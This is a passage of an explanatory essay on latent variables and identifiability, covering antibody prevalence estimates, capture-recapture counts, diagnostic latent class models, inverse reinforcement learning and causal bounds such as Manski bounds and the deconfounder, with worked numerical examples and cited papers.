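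Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that in large samples the shortest Bayesian intervals leave out part of the estimated identified set, while the usual confidence intervals extend beyond it. With 10,000 tests, a confidence interval for prevalence would reach about 13.1%, past the set's upper limit of 12.5%, while the first Bayesian's interval would stop at 12.2%. If the true prevalence were 12.4%, the Bayesian interval would exclude it in nearly every large sample, even though the model is true and the data are compatible with 12.4%.

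*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense when it is not identified in the ordinary sense. The prior does not change the likelihood, so this extra identification is only as trustworthy as the prior.

Gelman and Carpenter encountered this problem in data from April 2020, when a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, the team estimated that prevalence was between 2.5% and 4.2%. But a test with 98.5% specificity would give about 50 false positives in a sample of this size even if nobody had antibodies. In earlier trials, the test had given 2 false positives on 401 negative samples, which were too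 few samples to rule out a specificity that low with confidence. When Gelman and Carpenter included the uncertainty about the test's accuracy, their 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 1.8%.

The Stanford team later added results from other accuracy studies, 13 on specificity and three on sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter allowed accuracy to vary between studies. With a weak prior on how much it varies, their interval widened to 0 to 16%, because three studies were not enough to rule out a sensitivity so low that the test had missed most infections. A stronger prior narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%. They defended the stronger prior as reasonable knowledge about such tests, and it probably is, but most of the narrowing came from that prior rather than from the 3,330 tests.

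### Whether the fault lies in the data

In a reply to Steinhardt's essay on misspecification, a reader argued that the real problem is limited data. There may be too little data, which can cause errors even when the model is true, or there may be plenty of data that is "not rich enough to identify latents", which the reader thought could happen only in a misspecified model.

The objection is right about the analyst who reports 0 to 12.5%. That analyst's model is true but does not identify prevalence, so the reader's last point is mistaken. The remedy is a different kind of data, such as test results from people whose infection status the agency already knows. Good data on the test's accuracy would also correct the analyst who assumed a perfect test, if that analyst used them.

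Using the same data, one analyst reports 0 to 12.5% and the other reports 10% give or take 0.6, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption, not from poor data. Richer data do not always help someone who keeps a false assumption, as the estimate of 22% from double testing shows. In the earlier case of a straight line fitted to a curve, the error comes from the model class, no matter how much data there is.

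Another reader replied that a sufficiently capable AI system would try other curves in place of the straight line until one fitted. That would fix the statistical misspecification, but it would not help the system choose among the rows of the prevalence table, which already fit perfectly.

Widening the model class also has a drawback. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (Cademartori, 2023) shows that as a Bayesian keeps adding parameters to a model, eventually either the parameters become harder to infer or the predictions become harder to refute, unless the prior ties the parameters together closely enough. Cademartori does not take this as an argument against expansion in general. If the agency allowed for an imperfect test, it would replace a precise false answer with a wide range that contains the truth, and the range would stay wide until someone measured the test's accuracy.

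## Hidden variables that do not match their names

Each resident either has or hasn't been infected in the past, so an estimate of prevalence can be right or wrong. Other latent variables correspond less clearly to anything in the world. A researcher adds an unobserved quantity to a model, labels it "utility" or "number of species", fits the model to the observables, and then treats the fitted values as facts about whatever the label names. Steinhardt's 2017 essay, which the AI Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend) reposted in 2018, argues against that last step, because calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one.

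Steinhardt accepts that the step works with enough data if the model class contains the true model. The latent variable must also be identified, as the two tumour models showed.

### Drinks on warm days

In Steinhardt's example, an analyst infers how much consumers value different drinks (their utilities) from what they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The fitted model can compensate by attributing the effect of temperature to a recorded variable that correlates with it, increasing the uncertainty about everyone's utilities, or moving the utilities closer together so that chance explains why people switch drinks.

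In a made-up example, half the days at a café are warm. On warm days 90% of customers buy iced tea and the rest buy hot tea, and on cold days the shares are reversed. A standard choice model sets the odds of choosing iced tea at e^*u*, where *u* is its utility minus that of hot tea. Total sales split evenly, so a model fitted to total sales estimates *u* as 0, and the customers appear indifferent. In fact *u* is 2.2 on warm days and −2.2 on cold ones.

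Suppose the data also record whether the café put tables outside, which it did on 80% of warm days and 20% of cold ones. The tables don't affect anyone's taste in tea. Iced tea makes up 74% of sales on days with tables and 26% on days without, and the model reproduces both figures exactly by adding 2.1 to the utility of iced tea when tables are out. It will do equally well on held-out days. But if the owner starts putting the tables out every day, the model will predict that iced tea makes up 74% of sales, when the true share will be 50%.

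A true utility may not exist. Someone who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, has no consistent ranking of the three. Fitting a choice model to these decisions will still produce a utility for each option, and the three utilities will be equal.

Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by whether it leads to good predictions in many counterfactual settings, not just the one that produced the data. The café model fails this test if the settings include a cold day with tables outside. A variable that passed would have to be correct in every aspect that could be measured in one of those settings, but passing would not prove that it matches reality.

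One reader of the repost objected that siblings' eye colours predict each other very reliably although neither causes the other. The proposed test detects this only if the settings include an intervention on one sibling's eyes, which the essay does require when the question is causal. The same reader did not see how counterfactuals could help overcome misspecification, since a counterfactual is often what a researcher wants to know and a wrong model is one of the obstacles. This second objection is largely right, because the test defines a good answer but not how to reach it. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model on settings that nobody observes.

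Another reader objected to a different example in the essay, the correlation between margarine consumption and divorce. The reader argued that this correlation is a coincidence, so a model that relies on it is overfitted. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the café example, where the link between tables and iced tea is real and more data would confirm it.

### Animals that nobody catches

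Counting wild animals is a simpler case because the hidden variable is a single number, the population size. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and releases them, then later catches another 100 and finds marks on 20. If all the fish are equally easy to catch, about a fifth of them carry marks, so the lake holds about 500. But the biologist should expect the same catches if the lake holds 1,000 fish and half of them never enter a net.

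*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) reports that ecologists usually dismiss this problem by saying that they are estimating only the observable part of the population. That reply does not help if every animal can be caught but some are shy, and so harder to catch. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 fish have a 5% chance of being caught in each of two catches, and the other 200 have a 30% chance. Each catch then averages 40 shy fish and 60 bold ones, and on average 2 + 18 = 20 fish turn up in both. If all fish were equally easy to catch, these figures would imply a population of 100 × 100 / 20 = 500. But for a given population and average catch, variation between animals increases the overlap, so 500 is only the smallest population that fits, and any larger one also fits with enough variation.

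More catches narrow the range of possible population sizes, but not by enough to identify the true size. Link (2003) argued in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* that reasonable models can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. The table gives four of his examples, the last three from the 2004 paper. In each, two assumptions about how catchability varies lead to the same or nearly the same counts of animals caught once, twice and so on. A beta distribution is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and a logit-normal distribution is a normal distribution for the log-odds of capture.

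| Number of catches | Rival assumptions about catchability | Counts | Unseen animals per 100 seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two types of animal; beta | Identical | 31; 97 |
| 6 | Three types of animal; uniform | Identical | 15; 22 |
| 5 | Logit-normal; beta | Nearly identical | 83; 156 |
| 9 | Uniform; a curve built to mimic it | Identical | 11; 19 |

In the six-catch example, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once, so the disagreement does not depend on animals that are almost impossible to catch. The nine-catch example uses a curve that no ecologist would think of fitting. Link argued that if the true distribution happened to follow that curve, an ecologist who assumed a uniform distribution would get the population wrong and never find out.

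Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, defended the standard methods by proving that the data determine the population size once the analyst chooses a family of distributions. Three rounds of trapping are enough for the beta family, and four for a mixture of two types. Link accepted the proof in a published reply but found it "not very reassuring", because analysts usually choose a family for convenience. His reply gives an example in which the data cannot show which family to use. A survey with four rounds of trapping that catches 280 animals once, 180 twice, 120 three times and 70 four times implies a population of about 853 if there are two types of animal and 1,280 under a beta distribution.

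Holzmann and colleagues also suggested that an analyst unwilling to assume a family might prefer a nonparametric method, which does not specify the shape of the distribution. Link replied that such methods also rely on assumptions, but less visible ones. With many catches, a popular method called the jackknife amounts to fitting a polynomial to the counts and extending it back to zero captures. A polynomial through the four counts above gives an estimate of 450 unseen animals, between the 203 and 630 that the two families imply, but there is no biological reason to trust it.

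*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one way of fitting a model with an unspecified distribution converges to a lower bound on the share of animals that nobody has seen. This bound is useful to a biologist who wants a minimum, as long as nobody reports it as the size of the population.

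### Medical tests without a reference

Doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease but no *gold standard*, a reference method accurate enough to settle who is ill. A *latent class model* treats the disease as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimates each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. The simplest version assumes that the tests err independently.

Suppose 1,000 patients each take three equally accurate tests. On all three, 725 of them test negative. Another 75 test positive once, 75 twice and 125 three times. Two quite different models reproduce these counts exactly:

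| | Independent errors | Some cases always detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 21% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 67% |
| Specificity | 97% | 100% |
| Chance of disease after one positive result in three | 19% | 100% |

In the right-hand model, 300 patients are ill. The disease is advanced in 100 of them, and every test detects it. The other 200 are early cases, which each test has a 50% chance of detecting. There are no false positives. The left-hand model does not distinguish advanced cases from early ones, so in that model most single positives are false alarms. A doctor who relied on it might send home 75 ill people.

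A fourth test would expose the error here, because 7.5% of patients would test positive exactly twice out of four if the right-hand model is true, but only 2.7% if the left-hand model is. Such errors are often harder to detect in real studies. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) ran simulations based on three actual studies. They found that at the usual sample sizes, goodness-of-fit tests lack the power to detect violations of a model's assumptions that are large enough to matter.

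An analyst who suspects shared errors can add them to the model, but must choose their form. *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, by Erosheva and Joutard, describes two common choices. Some models include patients whom every test classifies correctly, as in the right-hand column. Others give each patient a normally distributed hidden trait that shifts all of that patient's results together. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, by Albert and Dodd (2004), showed that the wrong choice can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, likelihoods and other checks may not distinguish the models. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the two forms are typically very hard to distinguish with ten tests or fewer, and few studies could give each patient even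 ten.

Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas for the three-test case and concluded that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. They also questioned the hidden variable itself. Most diseases come in degrees, and several tests are likely to miss the same mild case. The model's "diseased" class may then be closer to "likely to test positive".

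These models can still be better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, treating a test this way biased the results much more than wrongly assuming independent errors did.

Albert and Dodd advised researchers to report a range of estimates from several models. The range shows readers how much the estimates depend on the assumptions, but it may not contain the true value. Erosheva and Joutard simulated large samples in which some patients always tested positive or always tested negative, and all four models they compared tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity.

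Researchers also can't count on knowing the direction of the error. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests*, a study of tests for river blindness, assumed independent errors and treated its accuracy estimates as upper limits, reasoning that shared errors make such models overstate both sensitivity and specificity. It therefore considered its main finding, that no test reached the World Health Organization's threshold for specificity, to be conservative. But in the table above, the model with independent errors overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

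### Clusters and physical constants

A model's fit can improve while its estimate of a hidden variable gets steadily worse. Biologists who measure a mixed population sometimes infer the number of species from the number of clusters in the data, usually assuming that measurements within a species follow a normal distribution. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2021), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that if the assumed distribution is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of clusters goes to zero as data accumulate, so the inferred number grows without limit.

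Extra clusters can compensate for a wrong assumption about the shape of each cluster. Suppose a single species has slightly skewed body lengths. Two overlapping normal curves will fit the skew a little better than one, say by 0.001 in average log-likelihood, so the total gain for *n* animals is 0.001*n*. The posterior's penalty for a cluster with its own mean, spread and weight is only about 1.5 ln *n*. At 1,000 animals the gain is 1 and the penalty about 10, so the posterior favours one species. At 100,000 the gain is 100 and the penalty about 17, so it favours two. A third curve might improve the fit by another 0.0001, which would outweigh the penalty at about 180,000 animals. The extra clusters make the model describe body lengths better, but they do not correspond to separate species.

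Engineers meet a similar problem when they *calibrate* a simulation, which means adjusting its physical constants until its output matches measurements. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning About Physical Parameters*, studied a simple machine whose simulator leaves out friction. Suppose the machine's efficiency is 0.65, so an effort of *x* would produce 0.65*x* of work without friction, but friction divides the output by 1 + *x*/20. An engineer takes 100 measurements at efforts spread evenly from 0 to 4, with a typical measurement error of 0.1, and fits a straight line through zero. The line fits closely, but its slope, which is the engineer's estimate of the efficiency, is about 0.566 with a standard error of about 0.005, more than 15 standard errors from the true value.

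The machine has a real efficiency of 0.65, whether or not the simulator is right. The fitted constant is also called efficiency, but its value depends on the range of efforts the engineer tried, just as the slope of a line fitted to a curve depends on which part of the curve is used.

As a remedy, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan examined adding a *discrepancy* term, an unknown function of *x* that stands for whatever the simulator leaves out. This stops the engineer from being confidently wrong, but a flexible discrepancy can offset almost any change in the efficiency, so the data alone no longer determine either one. They found that the engineer also needs realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. Here it would help to know that friction is negligible at very small efforts, because the curve's slope near zero then gives the efficiency.

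### Factors read as causes

Psychologists and political scientists often work with latent variables that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or ideology. A *factor model* explains the correlations among several measurements by supposing that they all reflect one hidden factor. In the linear version, measurement *i* is

$$X_i=\lambda_i\,\eta+\varepsilon_i,$$

where η is the factor, λ_i (the *loading*) is how strongly the measurement reflects it, and ε_i is everything else. On a statistical reading, η is just a convenient summary of the correlations. On a structural reading, it is a real quantity that causes the answers. Imai (2021), in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides, notes that many researchers regress an outcome on the estimated factor and interpret the result causally, even though the factor model does not distinguish the two readings.

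The slides discuss work by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt that makes the structural reading partly testable. If the factor is the only thing that influences the answers, and the answers themselves influence nothing, then any outside variable *Z* can be related to the answers only through η. With each measurement centred at zero, it follows that

$$\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}(X_j\mid Z=z)=\lambda_j\,\mathbb{E}(X_i\mid Z=z).$$

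Suppose two survey questions about life satisfaction have loadings of 1 and 0.5, and married people score 0.4 points higher than unmarried people on the first. Under the structural reading, they must then score 0.2 points higher on the second. If they score 0.5 points higher, something about marriage affects that answer other than through the hidden variable, even if the factor model fits the correlations between questions perfectly.

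Imai finds the structural reading plausible for some survey questions, such as whether respondents would change anything if they could live their lives over. It is less plausible when legislators' votes are used to measure ideology, because constituents' interests also affect votes, and votes affect elections. A factor that passes the test with marriage could still fail it with income, so how informative a pass is depends on which outside variables are used.

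### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Steinhardt was most concerned about hidden variables that represent preferences. A programmer who cannot define good driving might have a computer infer it from an expert driver's actions. Machine learning researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, and they call the inferred preferences a *reward function*. The inference needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions, and that model is bound to be imperfect.

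A student plays video games on 70% of evenings and studies on the rest. If the observer assumes that the student chooses what they value, with some random variation, the choice formula from the café example implies that the student values games 0.85 more than studying. But the student might instead value studying 1 more than games and give in to a temptation that adds 1.85 to the appeal of games. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, but an assistant acting on the first would recommend more games, while one acting on the second would help the student avoid them. The editor's note to the reposted essay concludes that, in general, a learner cannot simply infer people's biases along with their values. It discusses building in an explicit model of human biases, which would be incomplete but would do better than assuming that people choose perfectly.

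*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Steinhardt, 2017) describes mistakes beyond such biases. An observer may be wrong about what a person knew or which options they had, or may see only part of a long plan. For example, someone who endures months of unpleasant training for a race will seem to like the training if the data stop before race day.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Suppose drivers choose a dangerous manoeuvre once in 1,000 opportunities, purely from distraction. An observer who applies the choice formula and attributes every choice to preference will conclude that the safe option's reward is only 6.9 higher. If distraction caused one such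 choice in 10,000 opportunities, the figure would be 9.2. No finite figure is large enough for drivers who would refuse the manoeuvre whatever they were offered, yet in the first case the observer's model of their behaviour is wrong about only one action in 1,000.

Hong and colleagues also found conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays proportional to the error in the model, so better models of people should often help. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculated how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given size, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

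### Connecting a latent variable to something outside the model

The most direct remedy is to observe the hidden variable in some cases. In the three-test example, a hospital could give an expensive gold-standard test to 20 of the 75 patients with a single positive result. About four of them will be ill if the errors are independent, and all 20 will be if the other model is true. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that verifying even a small percentage of patients made the accuracy estimates depend little on the assumed form of the shared errors.

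*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefit of labelled data in machine learning, where engineers often combine several unreliable sources to label training data. One method estimates each source's accuracy from its agreement with two others. Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time, but two of them share some mistakes and so agree on 78% of cases, instead of the 68% expected if their mistakes were independent. The method rates those two at 87% and the third at 74%. It counts agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, and more unlabelled data will not correct this. A set of cases with known labels would show that all three are right 80% of the time.

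Chen and colleagues tested the method on real data using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true. The method scored 64.8 without labels and 71.8 with the same number of labelled examples. A correction that takes the median over many groups of three sources raised the unlabelled score to 68.1. This recovers part of the benefit of labels but adds the assumption that most groups are free of shared errors.

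Ecologists can't count the fish they never catch, but they can record characteristics that make an animal easy or hard to catch. Link recommended this in the reply to Holzmann and colleagues, rather than guessing the shape of the distribution of catchability. An engineer could measure the machine's efficiency at efforts small enough that friction doesn't matter.

Nobody can look up the student's true preferences in this way, but an observer could offer the student an app that blocks games in the evening. A student who simply likes games would probably turn it down, while one who is giving in to temptation may be glad to have it. Steinhardt proposed this kind of counterfactual test, which works because the two accounts predict different choices. If they agreed about every choice the student could face, the observer would need evidence other than behaviour to decide between them.

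## Causal effects and counterfactuals that data cannot settle

A causal question can be impossible to answer even when the data include every variable in it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. A doctor who asks how likely a disease is, given a symptom, is asking about *association*, or P(*y* | *x*). A patient who asks whether an aspirin would cure a headache is asking about *intervention*, or P(*y* | do(*x*)). A patient who took the aspirin and got better might ask whether the headache would have gone away anyway, which is a *counterfactual* question.

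*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each observed variable from other variables and background factors, along with probabilities for the background factors. The unchanged model gives the associations. To represent an intervention, a researcher replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. To answer a counterfactual question, the researcher also keeps only the values of the background factors that fit what happened.

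In one invented example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Without a certain drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. With it, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if doctors treated everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they treated no one. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, so the doctors were mostly right not to give it to them.

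### The causal hierarchy theorem

Anyone who knows the equations can answer all of these questions, but researchers usually have only data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never determine the answers at the next, because almost every structural causal model has another that agrees with it on everything at the lower level but disagrees at the higher one. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends this *causal hierarchy theorem* to models that describe a system in coarser terms than the process that generated the data.

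Associations alone never determine the effects of interventions. If the observed variables are related, a single hidden cause of all of them could produce the same relations without any of them affecting another. If they are unrelated, an effect could still be hidden. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and half of those who take it recover, as do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing. Or it could cure a quarter of all patients, but only ones whom doctors never treat. Giving it to everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

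In exceptional cases, experiments can settle counterfactuals. If a lamp is on whenever its switch is on and off whenever the switch is off, experiments can establish what the lamp would have done had someone left the switch alone. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that experiments can also settle counterfactuals in any other fully deterministic model.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. The theorem means that researchers need assumptions about how the data arose, such as which variables can affect which. It does not specify how far apart the possible answers are, since that depends on the data.

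### Three explanations of one correlation

Suppose a survey finds that half of adults exercise regularly (*X* = 1). Of those who do, 70% sleep well (*Y* = 1), compared with 30% of those who don't. Here are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | How it produces the data | Effect of exercise on sleeping well |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves sleep | Exercise raises the chance of sleeping well from 30% to 70% | 0.4 |
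| Easy jobs help with both | In the half of adults with easy jobs, 90% exercise and 75% sleep well; in the other half, 10% and 25% do | 0 |
| Good sleep leads to exercise | Half of adults sleep well; 70% of them exercise, compared with 30% of the rest | 0 |

In all three cases, 35% of adults exercise and sleep well, 35% do neither, 15% only exercise and 15% only sleep well. The three explanations are therefore observationally equivalent, however many people the survey covers.

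The possible effects also extend well beyond 0 and 0.4. If everyone exercised, the 35% who already exercise and sleep well would still do so, but the survey contains no information about how the half who don't exercise would sleep if they did. The share sleeping well could therefore be anything from 35% to 85%. In general,

$$P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)\;\le\;P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))\;\le\;P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)+P(X{=}0).$$

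By the same reasoning, if nobody exercised, between 15% and 65% would sleep well. The effect is the difference between the two shares, so it lies between 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3 and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Economists call these *Manski bounds*, after Charles Manski.

Both extremes are possible. The effect is 0.7 if everyone who exercises and sleeps well would sleep badly without exercise, and everyone who does neither would sleep well if they exercised. It is −0.3 if the 15% who exercise but sleep badly would sleep well without exercise, and the 15% who sleep well but don't exercise would sleep badly if they did.

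For any pair of yes-or-no variables, the width of this range is P(*X* = 0) + P(*X* = 1) = 1. The range always includes zero, so without further assumptions, observational data cannot show whether an effect is positive or negative. A researcher who assumes that exercise never harms anyone's sleep can narrow the range to between 0 and 0.7. One who assumes that nothing else links exercise to sleep gets exactly 0.4, but the survey would look the same if that assumption were false. Doubly robust estimators, which tolerate a mistake in one of two auxiliary models, still need an assumption of this kind.

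Recording another variable doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the survey also records whether people feel relaxed in the evening, and exercise and sleep turn out to be unrelated among people who are equally relaxed. Exercise may relax people, which helps them sleep, or sleeping well may relax people, which leads them to exercise more. Bareinboim and colleagues show that two such chains can give all three variables the same distribution. If 75% of people who exercise are relaxed, compared with 25% of those who don't, and 90% of relaxed people sleep well, compared with 10% of tense people, both chains reproduce the original survey results. Getting everyone to exercise would make 70% sleep well under the first chain and leave the figure at 50% under the second.

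Some patterns are more informative about causes. If exercise and sleep were unrelated overall but related among equally relaxed people, the simplest explanation would be that both affect relaxation. Algorithms that search for such patterns can often recover part of the causal structure, provided that no two effects cancel out exactly.

A trial that assigned exercise at random would find an effect of 0.4 if exercise improves sleep, and no effect under either of the other explanations in the table. Trials have overturned several well-known findings from observational medicine in this way.

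### Whether the patient would have recovered anyway

Even a perfect trial leaves some counterfactual questions open. Suppose a trial assigns a treatment (*X* = 1) at random, and half of each group recovers (*Y* = 1). Let *U* be a background factor that is 0 or 1 with equal probability for each patient. In one model, *Y* = *U*, so the treatment makes no difference to anyone. In another, *Y* = *X* xor *U*, so patients with *U* = 0 recover only if treated, and patients with *U* = 1 recover only if untreated.

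Both models predict a 50% recovery rate with or without treatment, so no trial of the treatment can distinguish them. For a treated patient who recovered, the first model implies that *U* = 1 and the patient would have recovered untreated, while the second implies that *U* = 0 and the patient would not have.

Which model is true would matter if someone found a way to measure *U*. Under the second model, doctors could then cure every patient by treating only those with *U* = 0, while under the first, measuring *U* would help no one.

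Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how much a combination of trials and ordinary records can reveal about such questions. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered untreated. Their bounds are

$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{P(Y{=}1)-P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}0))}{P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)}\right)\le \mathrm{PN}\le \min\!\left(1,\frac{P(Y{=}0\mid do(X{=}0))-P(X{=}0,Y{=}0)}{P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)}\right).$$

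The probabilities without do(·) come from records of ordinary practice, and those with do(·) come from a trial in the same population. In the coin example the bounds are 0 and 1, so they don't narrow down the probability.

The bounds on the probability of necessity are narrower when the treatment has an average effect. Suppose a trial finds that 70% of patients recover with treatment and 30% without. Of every 100 treated patients, 70 recover, and about 30 would have recovered untreated. Even if all 30 are among the 70, the other 40, or 57% of those who recovered, needed the treatment, so 57% is the lower bound. But all 70 may have needed it, in which case the 30 who would have recovered untreated are the 30 who did not recover, and the treatment harmed them. The trial is therefore compatible with a treatment that harms nobody and with one that harms 30% of patients. An analyst who assumes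 that it harms nobody gets a probability of necessity of exactly 57%, but cannot confirm that assumption from the trial.

Combining records with a trial can reveal more than either does alone. In the earlier example of the drug and resistance, 29% of the population takes the drug, 21.5% takes it and survives, and 7.5% takes it and dies. These records alone would allow any probability of necessity from 0 to 1. A trial would show that 60% of the population would die without the drug. Untreated deaths account for 48.3%, so the other 11.7% must be people who now take it. At most 7.5% die despite taking it, so the drug saves at least 4.2%, or about 20% of treated survivors, even though it would lower survival if everyone took it. The upper bound is 54% of treated survivors, and the true figure in the example is 30%.

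### The deconfounder

Assumption-free bounds are often too wide to act on, so researchers would like assumptions that they can check. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed a method that seemed to offer this. It deals with *confounders*, which are variables that influence both a cause and its outcome. If an analyst has recorded every confounder *u*, the effect of setting the causes to *a* is

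$$P(y\mid do(a))=\sum_u P(y\mid a,u)\,P(u),$$

as long as every combination of *a* and *u* can occur. The difficulty is that an analyst can rarely be sure of having recorded them all.

In Wang and Blei's main example, a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because it affects both a film's cast and its revenue. If the data don't include genre, the producer can fit a factor model to the casts. This model uses a hidden factor for each film to explain why certain actors tend to appear together. The producer then estimates each film's factor and uses it in the formula as if it were a recorded confounder. Wang and Blei called this method the *deconfounder*.

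Wang and Blei argued that a confounder that affects several actors makes their appearances correlated, so a factor that accounts for all the correlations must capture every such confounder. They still had to assume that no unrecorded confounder affects only one actor, but the producer can test the factor model by hiding part of each cast and checking how well the model predicts it. An ideal score is about 0.5, and they accepted anything above 0.1, a threshold they described as subjective.

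But a factor model can fit the casts perfectly and still miss a confounder. Suppose half of all films are dramas, which cast either both of two actors or neither, with equal probability. The rest are comedies, which cast exactly one of the two, each equally often. Over all films, each actor appears half the time, independently of the other. A model without any hidden factor therefore fits the casts exactly, and the producer finds nothing to adjust for. Each actor is equally common in both genres, so Wang and Blei's condition on single actors, as they stated it, is also satisfied. Yet every film with exactly one of the actors is a comedy, so if comedies earn more, the producer will conclude that hiring one actor is more profitable than hiring both, even if neither affects revenue.

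*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gives other cases where a trivial factor model fits. It accepts that methods like the deconfounder sometimes work but argues that making the causes independent is "a consequence, not a driver, of their success."

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that the problem remains even when the factor model finds the right kind of factor. One of the counterexamples uses linear relations and normal distributions. For example, suppose that each of three causes equals a hidden factor plus independent noise, where the factor and each noise term have a variance of 1. Each cause has an effect β on the outcome, and the factor has an effect γ. A regression of the outcome on the three causes gives each a coefficient of β + γ/4. If that coefficient is 0.5, then β could be 0.5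 with γ at 0, or 0 with γ at 2, or −0.5 with γ at 4. If the outcome is noisy enough, all three combinations give the recorded variables the same distribution. Estimating the factor doesn't help, because the best estimate is a quarter of the sum of the three causes, which are already in the regression. D'Amour also showed that adding more causes does not necessarily shrink this ambiguity relative to the size of the effects.

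Even if the data determine the factor model uniquely, they can leave the causal effect undetermined. When a cast leaves the genre uncertain, the data do not show how revenue depends on genre among films with that cast. When a cast reveals the genre exactly, the formula still requires the revenue of, say, a comedy with an action film's cast, and no such films exist. D'Amour proved that unless the causal effect happens to equal the plain association, identifying it requires assumptions about the form of the relation between the outcome, the causes and the hidden factor. In a simulation with 15,000 records, a weak penalty in the fitting procedure could move the estimate anywhere in the range of possible answers. Such choices are usually harmless, so an analyst could easily overlook their influence here.

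Adding two *proxy variables* to the data largely removed the penalty's influence, though the estimates still varied considerably between simulations. A proxy is a variable that the confounder affects but that has no causal connection of its own to the causes or the outcome. *Multiple Causes* (2019), a later account of the deconfounder, uses some of the causes as proxies to estimate the effects of others.

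### When adjustment for a recovered variable works

Wang and Blei's clearer assumptions, published in 2020, required a finite number of causes to reveal the hidden variable exactly. Adams and Hansen (2025), in *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*, considered this implausible. They studied the more modest goal of estimating the association between the outcome and one cause at a time, adjusted for all the others.

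The most natural application is genetics, where researchers often want to know whether a variant contributes to a disease, and ancestry can confound the answer. Adams and Hansen's result applies if the variants are independent among people of the same ancestry, and if the remaining variants reveal ancestry no matter which one is left out. Adjusting for all the other variants is then equivalent to adjusting for ancestry. The variant under study must also vary among people of the same ancestry. This condition is much easier to satisfy than D'Amour's requirement for estimating the effect of changing every cause at once, because thousands of variants together can reveal ancestry even if each one reveals very little.

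In Adams and Hansen's simulations, each case belonged to one of ten hidden groups. In large samples, the method put about 7% of cases in the wrong group with 125 variables and about 2% with 175. With 200 or more variables and a large enough sample, its estimates were almost as accurate as if the true groups were known. These simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, so they show that it can work but not how often real data satisfy those assumptions.

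*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) argues that analysts would do better to put all the recorded causes into an ordinary regression. Adams and Hansen quote its conclusion that, in practice, the factor-model method is "not a viable substitute for careful research design." They agree that adjusting for a recovered variable amounts to an extra assumption about how the other causes affect the outcome. But they point out that researchers can learn the hidden groups from large datasets that don't record the outcome, and that a single regression on millions of variants may be impractical.

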